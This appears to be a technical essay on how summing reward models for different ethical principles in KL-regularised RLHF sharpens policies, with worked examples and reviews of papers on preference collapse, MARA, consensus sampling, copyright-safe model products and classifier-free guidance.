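Reward models for different ethical principles probably do not fit this description. A welfare model and an honesty model measure different things, and a developer who adds their rewards because only one of the principles may be right is not collecting independent evidence about a single fact. Weighting the rewards by credences that sum to one suits that situation better, and it produces the geometric pool.

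### Agreement on only a few answers

The precision of a product of two Gaussian experts doesn't depend on their means, so the product is equally narrow whether the experts agree or not. For most other distributions, how narrow the product is depends on the pattern of agreement.

Suppose one expert gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 49.9%, 49.9% and 0.2%, and another gives them 0.2%, 49.9% and 49.9%. Each expert's distribution has an entropy of 0.71 nats. Their geometric pool gives B 89% and has an entropy of only 0.43 nats, even though its exponents sum to one. The pool concentrates on B because it is the only answer to which both experts give substantial probability. If the experts had identical distributions, the pool would have the same distribution and be no sharper.

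When experts favour different answers, their geometric pool can be more varied than even their mixture. For example, if two experts assign probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) to three answers, each has an entropy of 0.39 nats. Their mixture is (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), with an entropy of 0.86 nats. Their geometric pool is about (0.447, 0.447, 0.105), with an entropy of 0.96 nats. The first two answers each have a low probability under one expert, which makes their geometric means small, so rescaling roughly doubles the probability of the third. Even the summed-reward policy with a uniform reference has an entropy of 0.80 nats, about twice that of either expert.

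The extra variety in the pool may be unwelcome, since it comes from an answer to which both experts assign low probability. But the example shows that products are not always less varied than mixtures. A mixture's entropy is never below the weighted average of its experts' entropies, whereas a geometric pool's entropy can be.

### Reward models that repeat one another

Two reward models trained on similar data can behave almost identically. Summing the rewards of N exact copies has the same effect as using one copy and dividing β by N.

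Real reward models fall somewhere between copies and independent judges. Suppose that ten reward models each have scores with a standard deviation of 1 across the reference policy's answers, and that every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum is 10 + 90ρ. If the total reward also follows a normal distribution with variance v, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference is v/(2β²). With a uniform reference, that divergence is exactly the entropy that training removes. At β = 1 the divergences are:

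| Correlation between reward models | Sum of ten rewards (nats) | Average of ten rewards (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 27.5 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 |

A single reward model would give 0.5 nats. Averaging unrelated reward models moves the policy much less than any one of them would, because their preferences mostly cancel. In the four-answer example, the two rewards have a correlation of −0.69, which is why the geometric pool is flatter than the principle policies. Real rewards are only roughly normal, so these numbers show the general pattern but don't predict exact values.

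Correlation also determines what the policy sharpens towards. Ten reward models built from the same language model, with comparisons labelled by the same judge, would probably share some biases unrelated to ethics. Their scores partly cancel where the principles conflict, but a shared bias adds up in full. For example, if each model gives an extra 0.2 points to answers that open with a compliment, the sum gives those answers an extra 2 points, which multiplies their odds by about 7 at β = 1 and by nearly 500 million at β = 0.1.

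A reward can also count the reference policy a second time. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) analyses rewards built from the model's own probabilities and finds that the best policy moves probability towards answers that were already likely. If part of the reward is λ · log π_ref(y), the exponent on the reference policy rises from 1 to 1 + λ/β. At β = 0.1, setting λ = 0.1 doubles the exponent. A reward model that scores familiar phrasing slightly higher could unintentionally have much the same effect.

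### How near-ties break

Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to two wordings of the gentle but honest reply in the example, and the total reward of one is 0.5 points higher. At β = 1 the odds favor the higher-reward wording by 1.6 to 1, so both remain common. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 148 to 1, and users would hardly ever see the lower-reward wording.

Five reward models that each score the first wording 0.1 points higher are enough to produce that gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 0.1-point difference corresponds to raters choosing the first wording only 52.5% of the time. A difference that small could easily come from the choice of training comparisons or their order. Retraining the reward models might reverse it, and the policy would then give the other wording almost every time.

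### Majorities raised to a high power

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, connect this effect to the share of people who hold a view. If a proportion p of raters prefer answer y to answer y′, a reward model that fits them perfectly scores y higher by log(p/(1 − p)). Putting that gap into the closed form gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β),

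with 1 − p in place of p for the other answer. KL-regularised training therefore raises the majority's share to the power 1/β. The paper gives a typical range for β of 0.01 to 0.1, which means powers of 10 to 100. Their example is the 80/20 preference that amounted to a veto in the previous section. At β = 0.1 and with a neutral reference policy, the majority's answer gets a probability of 99.9999%, even if the other answer is perfectly good.

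The result extends to several answers if p is the share of people who like each answer best and a single reward function can represent their preferences. In the paper's hypothetical survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education, 15% a basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, one accurate reward model reproduces those shares. Adding an identical second reward model squares them, giving 81%, 11%, 6% and 3% after rescaling. Ten copies at β = 1, or one at β = 0.1, give the minimum wage answer a probability of 99.996%.

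In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) had earlier called the near-total loss of minority views "preference collapse". They attribute it mainly to the reference policy. Even with a perfect reward model and β = 1, the trained policy multiplies people's preferences by the reference policy's, so an even split among raters becomes 99 to 1 if the reference policy favours one answer by 99 to 1. Such lopsided pairs were common among answers sampled from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, perhaps because answers differ in length and each extra token lowers an answer's probability. High exponents and a biased reference policy are separate problems, and fixing one can leave the other in place.

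### Separating variety from closeness to the reference

Slocum and colleagues trace the high power to the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It can be written as

KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

The first term is the cross-entropy, −Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y), which is large when the policy gives answers that are improbable under the reference. The second is the policy's entropy. Weakening the penalty lets the policy move further from the reference, but also reduces the reward for variety by the same factor.

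Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the terms separate weights. It maximises

E[r(y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref),

and the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary training. Setting α above β gives the ordinary optimum raised to the power β/α, so the ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole answers. With α = 1 and a neutral reference, the 80/20 preference stays 80/20.

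Most systems instead apply a temperature to each token, which flattens the distribution over the next word. Over a long answer, this adds many small chances of choosing a nonsensical word. A temperature on whole answers preserves their order of probability, so the best answer stays the most likely.

The method differs from averaging the rewards only in the exponent on the reference policy. For N summed rewards, setting α to N · β gives π_ref(y)^(1/N) times the exponential of the average reward divided by β. The geometric pool has the same second factor but keeps the exponent on the reference policy at 1. This matters because the reference policy also keeps the text fluent. When Xiao and colleagues removed it altogether, the perplexity of OPT-1.3B's answers (a measure of how improbable each token is, where lower values usually mean better text) rose to over 2,300, compared with about 7 under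 ordinary training. They then restricted the pure entropy term to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference policy. This brought the trained models closer to the reward model's preferences, with the KL divergence falling from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

Slocum and colleagues tested their method, Soft Preference Learning, in three settings, using models with 7 billion parameters, β = 0.1 and a version of the objective that, like DPO, learns directly from pairs of answers. In the first, they trained on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, then sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of quality against three measures of variety. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a token-level temperature in all nine combinations, and in six of those it beat every other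 sampling method they tried. In stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising its token-level temperature to 1.4 produced more names but also many strings that weren't words.

The second test gave models up to 128 attempts at each mathematics problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard problems from a school mathematics set, Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary DPO by 10% at 128 attempts and beat DPO with a raised token-level temperature by 4%. It matched ordinary DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts. Such a gain depends on a checker that can recognise the right answer among many, which a user asking an ethical question usually doesn't have.

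The third test measured calibration by comparing the models' confidence with their accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmarks TruthfulQA and MMLU. DPO made calibration worse than in the starting model. Raising the whole-answer temperature during training made it better than in the starting model, and temperatures slightly above 1 also gave higher accuracy than DPO.

Quality fell at high temperatures, and the best results came between ordinary training and full proportionality. The useful settings may still be far from proportional. For example, a whole-answer temperature of 1.2 did fairly well on all the mathematics problems, but at β = 0.1 it still turns an 80/20 preference into odds of about 100,000 to 1. The experiments therefore suggest that a modest increase in entropy helps, but they don't show that a model can fully match people's preferences and still write well.

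### Equal rewards and uneven answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that maximising the objective often reduces variety, even with perfect optimisation and unlimited computing power. Their argument rests on the odds formula from the previous section, which multiplies the reference policy's odds by the exponential of the reward gap divided by β.

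If two answers have equal reference probabilities, the ratio of their final probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. For a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, the answer with the higher reward is more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays the same as in the reference policy, whatever β is. This case is common in mathematics and programming, where training typically gives every correct answer a reward of 1. Reducing β makes wrong answers rarer, but a correct approach that starts out 15 times less likely than another stays 15 times less likely at the optimum.

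When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely. In one simulation, an answer with a reward of 0.75 was about 6.7 times as likely under the reference policy as one with a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the more likely answer changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. A developer could in principle choose β to balance two answers, but a single value generally can't balance many.

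GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold above which an answer counts as good. From the good answers in a batch it picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. It leaves rewards below the threshold alone and replaces the reward of every good answer y with

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

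Substituting this into the closed form cancels π_ref(y) and leaves π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β) for every good answer, so the target distribution is uniform over the good answers and follows the ordinary formula for other answers. The adjustment is small. An answer 15 times less likely than the anchor gets the anchor's reward plus 2.7β.

In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to produce either a 1 or a 2 in a specified format. Either number earned a reward of 1. Under ordinary training, across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run ended with the model producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format. Equal rewards should have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the ordinary runs seem to have lost more variety than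 the formula predicts. *DISA* (2026) cites reports that PPO and GRPO concentrate probability on a few high-reward answers, so the training algorithm may account for some of the loss.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat prompts with a learned reward model, and tested it on creative questions with a different reward model. They added MARA to an algorithm similar to RLOO, so RLOO is the closest comparison. One MARA run used the usual KL penalty, and the other used the reverse, KL(π_ref‖π).

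| Model | Training reward | Separate test reward | Variety of phrases | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

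MARA scored higher on the test reward and on variety of phrases, but it did not improve variety of meaning, which stayed below its level before training. The standard error on the number of distinct kinds of answer is about 0.25, so only the run with the reversed penalty clearly beats RLOO on that measure. One possible reason for the mixed result is that MARA's target is uniform over strings, so a kind of answer with a thousand good phrasings gets a thousand times the probability of a kind with one.

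The last experiment used models that generate candidate drug molecules. On two tasks and at two quality thresholds, MARA increased the average number of unique high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12% over an established algorithm. Its molecules covered about as many broad structural types as the established algorithm's, or slightly fewer.

If a developer has several ethical principles, MARA's effect would depend heavily on how they define a good answer. A threshold on the total reward would count the comforting lie as good whenever its welfare score is high enough, and MARA would then make it as likely as the honest reply. Requiring a minimum score on every principle would exclude the lie, and MARA would still make the answers that pass equally likely.

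### Sharpening as noise removal

A policy that faithfully copies its raters also copies their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible reason why high temperatures hurt quality. Raters in their helpfulness and harmlessness data disagree 37% of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement is thought to be random. When disagreement is random, sharpening works like a majority vote. If 60% of raters choose the better of two answers and the rest choose wrongly by accident, a policy with a neutral reference gives the worse answer 40% of the time at β = 1, but less than 2% of the time at β = 0.1.

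Some evidence supports this defence for tasks where answers are right or wrong. Ordinary DPO was best on the easier mathematics problems, as described above. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) reports that for 3-billion-parameter models, sharpening the distribution during generation can give first-attempt accuracy competitive with reinforcement learning on task rewards, although training on a sharpening objective was highly unstable.

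The defence of sharpening assumes that the minority is mistaken. Training applies the same exponent whether the disagreement comes from a slip of attention, an indifferent choice between synonyms or a considered moral view, because the reward model records only how often each answer won. Removing slips improves the policy, but removing synonyms makes its writing repetitive, and removing moral disagreement suppresses views that some people hold for good reasons.

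Sharpening also can't remove errors in the reward models' scores. Summing the scores of ten reward models with independent errors does help, because a real difference in quality that all ten detect grows tenfold, while the typical total error grows only about threefold. But averaging the scores gives the same ratio of signal to error and the same ranking of answers. The extra sharpening from summing only makes the policy choose the top-ranked answer more consistently, even when errors put it on top. A developer can get most of the noise reduction by averaging, and can then choose β separately.

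### Whether the KL penalty prevents collapse

Some researchers say that the KL penalty rules out collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof based on the fact that every answer the reference policy can give stays possible after training, which is also what makes a veto soft. The paper concludes that the policy can't collapse to a deterministic one.

The theorem is correct, but it guarantees very little variety. A policy that gives one answer 99.9999% of the time satisfies it as long as every other answer gets some share of the remaining millionth. The paper adds that the policy concentrates near the highest-scoring answers as the penalty shrinks towards zero. The penalty preserves variety when β is large compared with the differences in total reward between answers. Adding reward models tends to increase those differences, so a β that worked for one reward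 model may be far too small for ten.

The penalty can also fail during training, because algorithms usually estimate it from the policy's own samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that if training has already made a rare correct line of reasoning almost impossible, the samples may no longer include it, and a penalty calculated from them can't directly restore it. The paper treats the penalty as a way to limit drift early on. *SAGE*, a method for training reasoning models, addresses a related problem, which is that the penalty can concentrate learning on approaches that are already dominant. It keeps the penalty, since dropping it can lead models to exploit flaws in the reward, but reshapes the reference that the penalty pulls towards.

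Another proposal is to use a different divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) uses penalties calculated on samples from the initial policy and reports better single-attempt and repeated-attempt accuracy on mathematics and database queries. GX-Chen and colleagues are more sceptical. They find that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities, and that reversing the KL divergence still preserves the reference policy's ratio between equally rewarded answers.

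The two positions are compatible to some extent. With the reversed penalty, the best policy is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. For two answers with equal reference probabilities and a reward gap of 0.5, this gives odds of about 10 to 1 at β = 0.1, compared with 148 to 1 under the usual penalty. The reversed penalty is therefore gentler on near-ties, though it can't correct a biased reference. It also breaks the link between adding and multiplying, because the reward no longer appears in an exponential, and the policy for a sum of rewards is no longer a product of the principle policies.

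## What is left when the experts disagree

The weighted geometric means that make up a geometric pool add up to less than one unless the experts agree completely. Their sum is the overlap,

Z = Σ Π π_i(y)^(w_i), with weights that sum to one,

where the outer sum runs over all answers. The overlap is 1 when the experts have identical distributions and 0 when every answer is impossible under at least one of them.

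In the four-answer example, with weights of one half, the geometric means are 0.058 for the comforting lie (A), 0.058 for the blunt truth (B), 0.258 for the gentle but honest reply (C) and 0.035 for the change of subject (D). They sum to about 0.41, so rescaling divides each by 0.41 and raises C from 26% to 63%.

The overlap Z also measures how much the maximum of the training objective falls when the principles share one policy. That maximum is β · log S, where S is the rescaling constant from the closed form of the best policy. Substituting the closed form of each principle policy into Z shows that β · log(1/Z) is the weighted average of the principles' separate maxima minus the maximum for the averaged reward. In the example, the maximum is 0.97 for each principle alone and 0.07 for the averaged reward. The difference, 0.90, is log(1/0.41) up to rounding.

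### Why products suit a single truth

Suppose that P is a true distribution that every expert tries to model, such as the actual frequencies of words in English text. Hinton, in *Products of Experts*, states that the geometric pool's KL divergence from P is never larger than the weighted average of the experts' divergences, and that the gap is exactly log(1/Z):

KL(P‖pool) = Σ w_i · KL(P‖π_i) − log(1/Z).

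This follows because an answer's log-probability under the pool is the weighted average of its log-probabilities under the experts, plus log(1/Z) from the rescaling. The log(1/Z) term is the same for every answer, so averaging over P leaves it unchanged.

Suppose C is the right answer in the example, so P gives it all the probability. Each principle policy gives C 26% and puts 70% on a wrong answer. The two policies favour different wrong answers, so each lowers the probability of the other's in the pool, and C rises to 63%. If the policies were identical, the pool would match them and C would stay at 26%. This illustrates Hinton's point that experts help by disagreeing about data that never occur.

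Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, saw this benefit in small language models. They trained two models on separate halves of a web-text dataset and took the rescaled geometric mean of their next-token probabilities. The prediction loss fell from 3.20 to 3.13 for models with 350 million parameters, and from 3.87 to 3.70 for models with 125 million. The two models in each pair were imperfect estimates of the same human-written text.

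### When the experts hold different values

Hinton's inequality compares the pool with the average expert, which is a weak standard if one expert is right and the other is badly wrong. The table gives each distribution's divergence, in nats, from a truth that puts all its probability on one answer. This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the distribution gives that answer.

| Right answer | Welfare policy | Honesty policy | Average of the two | Geometric pool | Mixture |
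|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (comforting lie) | 0.35 | 5.35 | 2.85 | 1.96 | 1.04 |
| C (gentle, honest) | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 1.35 |
| D (change of subject) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.46 | 3.35 |

The pool beats the average by 0.90 nats in every row, including the one where the right answer is to change the subject. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves the relation for any distribution P. Z doesn't depend on P, so a large gain means only that the experts disagree a lot and is no evidence that the pool has moved towards the right answer.

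We can check two weather forecasters against the weather, but a welfare principle and an honesty principle may not be estimates of the same thing, and there is no agreed P to check them against. If one principle is correct, its policy is the truth, and the mixture comes closer to it than the pool does. With the welfare policy as the truth, the mixture's divergence is 0.46 nats and the pool's is 0.85. If the best answer is one that both principles can accept, the pool does better, as in the row for C. A developer who cites Hinton's inequality in favour of a product is therefore assuming that the best answer is usually one both principles can accept.

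### How compromise answers arise

The product of two Gaussian experts with the same variance σ², centred at −m and +m, is a Gaussian centred at 0. If each expert has a weight of one half, the product's variance is also σ². When m is 3σ, each expert assigns only 2.3% of its probability to the region within one σ of 0, but the product assigns 68% there. A mixture of the two experts keeps both peaks and assigns 2.3% to that region.

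The overlap of the two experts is exp(−m²/(2σ²)). It is 1 when m is 0, about 0.011 when m is 3σ, and about 2 × 10^−22 when m is 10σ. Yet the pool is the same bell curve in all three cases. Someone who sees only samples from the pool can't tell whether 0 is the most probable value under both experts or extremely improbable under both.

Whether a compromise between experts is sensible depends on the subject. If one expert puts a fair price at £80 and another at £120, £100 may suit both, but if one doctor recommends surgery and another recommends drugs, half an operation helps nobody. A reward model that scores half an operation very low would keep the product away from it, so the problem is worst where the scores are unreliable. Scores for compromise answers may often be unreliable, because neither principle policy produces such answers often, and comparisons collected from such policies would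 include few of them. The product then concentrates probability on those answers.

### Acceptable to everyone or merely unopposed

The two principles agree that C is fairly good and that D is fairly bad, but D can still win if better answers are missing. Suppose that the reference policy never produces C and gives A, B and D equal probability, and that each reward model scores the other principle's favourite at −6 instead of −3. Both models still score D at −1.

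Each principle policy now gives D, the change of subject, less than 5%. The geometric pool gives it 58%, and the summed-reward policy gives it 79%. D gets the most probability because A and B each score very badly on one principle, while D is mediocre on both. The overlap is only 0.08, but the rescaled distribution doesn't show this.

A small β makes this much more extreme. Suppose β is 0.1, the reference policy is neutral, and raters of each kind prefer their favourite answer to an evasive one 80% of the time and to the other side's favourite 98.4% of the time. Each principle policy then gives the evasive answer a probability of about one in a million. The pool gives it 99.8%, because each favourite's geometric mean across the two policies is about a thousand times smaller than the evasive answer's. The pool therefore returns a vetoed answer, since at least one expert vetoes each of the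 three.

One way to tell a good compromise from an evasive answer is to compare each principle policy with the reference policy. In the original example, C has a probability of 25.8% under each principle policy, close to its 25% under the reference policy. In the modified example, each principle alone cuts D from 33% to under 5%, and only their product raises it. The test is rough because a very high welfare score for A would lower C's probability under the welfare policy even if C's own score stayed the same. Comparing each score with that of a fixed reference answer, as Wang and colleagues do in their log-sigmoid transformation, avoids this problem.

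Refusals and vague replies are obvious candidates for answers to which no expert gives a low probability, since they fit almost any prompt and contain little that could violate a principle. How often the combined model produces them would depend on how heavily the reward models penalise unhelpfulness.

### New combinations of old constraints

Compromise can also produce something better than either expert would usually offer. Hinton fitted 15 experts to a grid of clusters with one position empty. When he drew 300 points from the fitted product, some landed in that position. One expert's Gaussian runs along the position's row and another's runs along its column, so the product has high density where they cross. A mixture with one component per cluster would have left the position empty.

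Reward models can combine in the same way when they score different features of an answer. Suppose four replies are either gentle or harsh and either true or false, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. The welfare policy gives each gentle reply 45% and each harsh reply 5%, regardless of truth. The honesty policy gives each true reply 45% and each false reply 5%, regardless of tone. The gentle, true reply gets 45% under the mixture of the two policies, 56% under the geometric pool and 81% under the summed-reward policy. The overlap is 0.80, about twice as high as in the four-answer example, where the welfare model rewards a lie.

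Low overlap doesn't always mean conflict, however. For example, two Gaussians that are each ten times as long as they are wide can share a centre and cross at right angles. Their overlap is only 0.20, although the centre is the most probable point under both. Each is wide in the direction where the other is narrow, so most of the probability of each lies where the other has little. To detect real conflict, a developer should also compare the probability each expert gives the product's answers with the probability it gives its own best answer.

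### Copyright protection by multiplying models

Vyas and colleagues deliberately use products to remove what only one model has learned, so that a generative model does not reproduce copyrighted works in its training data. They split the data in two, with each work in only one half, and train one model on each half, so every work is missing from at least one model's training data. They then combine the models by taking either the smaller of the two probabilities for each output or their geometric mean, and rescale the results to sum to one.

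Suppose two models each put half their probability on a memorised text, a different one for each model, and the other half on a distribution they share. Each model gives the other's memorised text zero probability. Both rules then remove the memorised texts and return the shared distribution. A mixture would still output one of the memorised texts half the time.

The formal standard, near access-freeness, requires the combined model to stay within k bits of a model that had no access to the work. For the minimum rule, let M be the sum over all outputs of the smaller probability. The smaller probability never exceeds that of the model without access, and rescaling multiplies it by 1/M, so the combined model is at most 1/M times as likely to copy the work as the model without access. For the geometric mean, the KL divergence from either model is at most 2 · log(1/Z). This limits only the average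 log-ratio, so limiting copying also requires assuming that the log-ratio rarely strays far from its average. If the two models share no outputs, no distribution can meet the standard for any finite k.

In the four-answer example, the minimum rule has an M of 0.30 and gives C 85%, D 12%, and A and B 1.6% each. The geometric pool gives A and B 14% each, so the minimum rule enforces vetoes much more strictly. But the minimum rule also rescales, which raises D, the change of subject, from 3.5% to 12%.

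A variant of the method draws from a model trained on all the data and keeps an output only if that model's probability for it is at most 2^k times the probability under each of the models trained on half the data. Vyas and colleagues tested this by adding many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, so that the copies made up about 2% of the training data. With k set at 500, the filter rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 images that passed was a copy. Even a factor of 2^500 would leave a copy very unlikely, because they estimate that a model without access to a given image would produce it with a probability of around 2^−7680.

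That margin is specific to copying. A long text or a detailed image is so unlikely to arise by accident that even a weak multiplicative guarantee rules it out. A bad moral answer may be a single common sentence that the opposing principle policy gives a probability of 1%. A factor of 100 would then put the upper bound at 100%, which guarantees nothing.

Even for copyright, the definition has critics. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) argues that a sound definition must exclude "tainted" models, which let users who know nothing about the training data reproduce parts of it verbatim. It proposes a stricter standard and proves that differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single training example, meets it.

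### Abstaining when the overlap is low

A pool always returns an answer, but a system could instead decline to answer when the experts share too little. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give an algorithm that does this. It takes k models, of which the developer hopes that at least s are safe without knowing which ones. In each round it picks a model at random, draws an answer y from it, and accepts the answer with probability

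(average of the s smallest probabilities of y) / (average of all k probabilities of y).

If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

The chance of drawing y in a round is the average of all k probabilities, so the chance of drawing and accepting it is the average of the s smallest. This is at most the average probability that the s safest models give y. Over R rounds, the probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This bound holds for any set of unsafe answers, so the developer never has to define the set. The probability of abstaining is exactly (1 − M)^R, where M is now the sum over all answers of the average of the s smallest probabilities. Raising R makes abstention rarer but weakens the risk guarantee, and Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve one without worsening the other.

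With two principle policies and s = 1, M is again the sum of the smaller probabilities. In the original example, each round succeeds 30% of the time, and the system abstains after five rounds 16% of the time. In the modified example without C, each round succeeds less than 5% of the time, and the system abstains 78% of the time. The geometric pool answers every time in both cases, so abstention recovers the information that rescaling discards.

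Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images with hidden messages. They used Janus-Pro-7B to create three sources for each of 30 prompts. Two were ordinary, and the third encoded a fictitious 20-digit credit card number, which a decoder recovered from every one of its images. A plain mixture of the three would return such an image a third of the time, but consensus sampling with s = 2 never did. Its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four.

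This is a favourable test, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a sanity check. With 30 prompts, the 95% interval for the unsafe rate still extends to 12%. The two ordinary sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely. By the formula, about half of the rounds should succeed, which implies a 6% abstention rate after four rounds. The observed rate of zero was therefore probably partly luck.

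Separately trained models may overlap far less. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap could shrink exponentially with the length of the answer, since small differences in habit accumulate. If three models include two safe ones with a shared minimum of 0.2, the abstention rate is at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing a rate below 5% would then take 29 rounds, which multiplies the permitted risk by 29. Kalai and colleagues see more promise in short, constrained answers such as yes or no, or in steering all the models towards the outputs of one small trusted model. Differences in habit may also accumulate more slowly than expected, because a good model tends to continue in the style in which an answer began.

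*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) says that consensus sampling gives only partial control over risk and proposes an extension that tracks failed rounds to identify which models are unsafe for a given task. Applying this extension to ethical principles would be contentious, because a principle whose policy often blocks agreement might be mistaken, or it might be the only one that accounts for a serious wrong.

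Abstaining also has moral drawbacks, because a system that declines whenever its principles conflict would fail on the very dilemmas for which the developer combined several principles. When s is 1, a single extreme reward model could also make the system abstain on nearly everything. The developer could instead use the overlap, with fewer drawbacks, to find prompts that need more comparisons or a human decision before training. The developer has to measure the overlap separately, since a model trained on the summed reward contains only the rescaled result. One way is to score a sample of the reference policy's answers with every reward model and estimate Z from those scores, though at a small β this is as difficult as the estimate needed for a floor.

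### Whole answers and single tokens

For sequences, Hinton defines the product over the whole sequence. Vyas and colleagues apply their rules to language models one token at a time and leave whole strings to later work. The two procedures give different results, as in the two-token example from Kurennoy and colleagues.

Suppose two experts each give the first tokens a and b probability 0.5. After a, one expert gives two possible continuations probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.01 and 0.99. After b, the experts agree completely. In a token-by-token pool, 50% of answers start with a, but in a pool over whole answers, only about 17% do.

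The difference comes from a factor that the token-by-token rule leaves out. After a prefix h, the whole-answer pool gives the next token t a probability proportional to

Π π_i(t|h)^(w_i) · Z(h, t),

where Z(h, t) is the overlap between the experts' distributions over everything that could follow t. In the example, the overlap is 2 · √(0.99 · 0.01), or about 0.20, after a, and 1 after b. Multiplying each by 0.5 and rescaling gives 17% and 83%. The token-by-token rule is correct only when the overlap of what follows is the same for every possible next token.

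Leaving out this factor weakens vetoes. Each of the two contested answers has a probability of only 0.5% under one expert, yet the token-by-token rule produces each 25% of the time, because the only two continuations after a are equally contested. The whole-answer pool produces each about 8% of the time. If the experts' preferences after a were 0.9999 to 0.0001, the whole-answer pool would start with a only 2% of the time, while the token-by-token rule would still do so half the time.

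A decoder can correct for the missing factor by resampling finished answers. At each step it computes the overlap of the next-token distributions to rescale them. The product of these overlaps along an answer is proportional to the answer's probability under the whole-answer pool divided by its probability under the token-by-token rule. The decoder can therefore write many answers and resample them with these products as weights. In the example, the weight is 0.20 for answers that start with a and 1 for those that start with b. The method needs a lot of computation for long answers. If the geometric mean of the overlaps is 0.98, their product over 500 tokens is about 0.00004, and small differences in that mean between answers make the weights very unequal.

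Training on summed rewards targets the whole-answer product, which includes this factor. The factor strengthens vetoes but can also encourage evasion. If a begins a definite position and b begins a remark that there are many views, the whole-answer product favours b because the experts agree on what follows it. Experiments that blend separately trained models one token at a time would understate both effects. Diffusion models, which build up an image over many small steps, have the same gap when developers multiply their distributions step by step.

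## What image generators show: guidance trades variety for fidelity

Image generators provide some of the clearest measurements of how variety changes as a product of distributions gets sharper. Almost all modern text-to-image systems use classifier-free guidance, as Bradley and Nakkiran note in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024). The distribution that guidance is meant to sample from has the same form as the best policy for a single reward with a KL penalty, and stronger guidance corresponds to a larger weight on that reward.

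### How guidance works

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise to images. In training, developers add a random amount of Gaussian noise to a real image and have a network predict that noise. The best prediction is proportional to the score, the gradient of the noisy images' log-density, which points toward more probable images. To make a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, using the score at each step. The DDPM sampler also adds a little fresh noise at every step, while the DDIM sampler adds none, so its starting noise determines the final image.

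The network can also take a condition c, such as a class label or a text prompt. It then estimates the score of p(x|c), the distribution of images that fit the condition, instead of that of p(x), the distribution of all images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to do both by hiding the label in a fraction of the training examples, with 10% and 20% working about equally well. At each sampling step they compute both scores and extrapolate from one through the other:

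guided score = unconditional score + γ · (conditional score − unconditional score).

At γ = 1 this is ordinary conditional sampling, and above 1 it overshoots. Scores are gradients of log-densities, so adding and subtracting them corresponds to multiplying and dividing the densities. The rescaling constant doesn't depend on x and drops out of the gradient. The intended target is therefore

p_γ(x) ∝ p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ).

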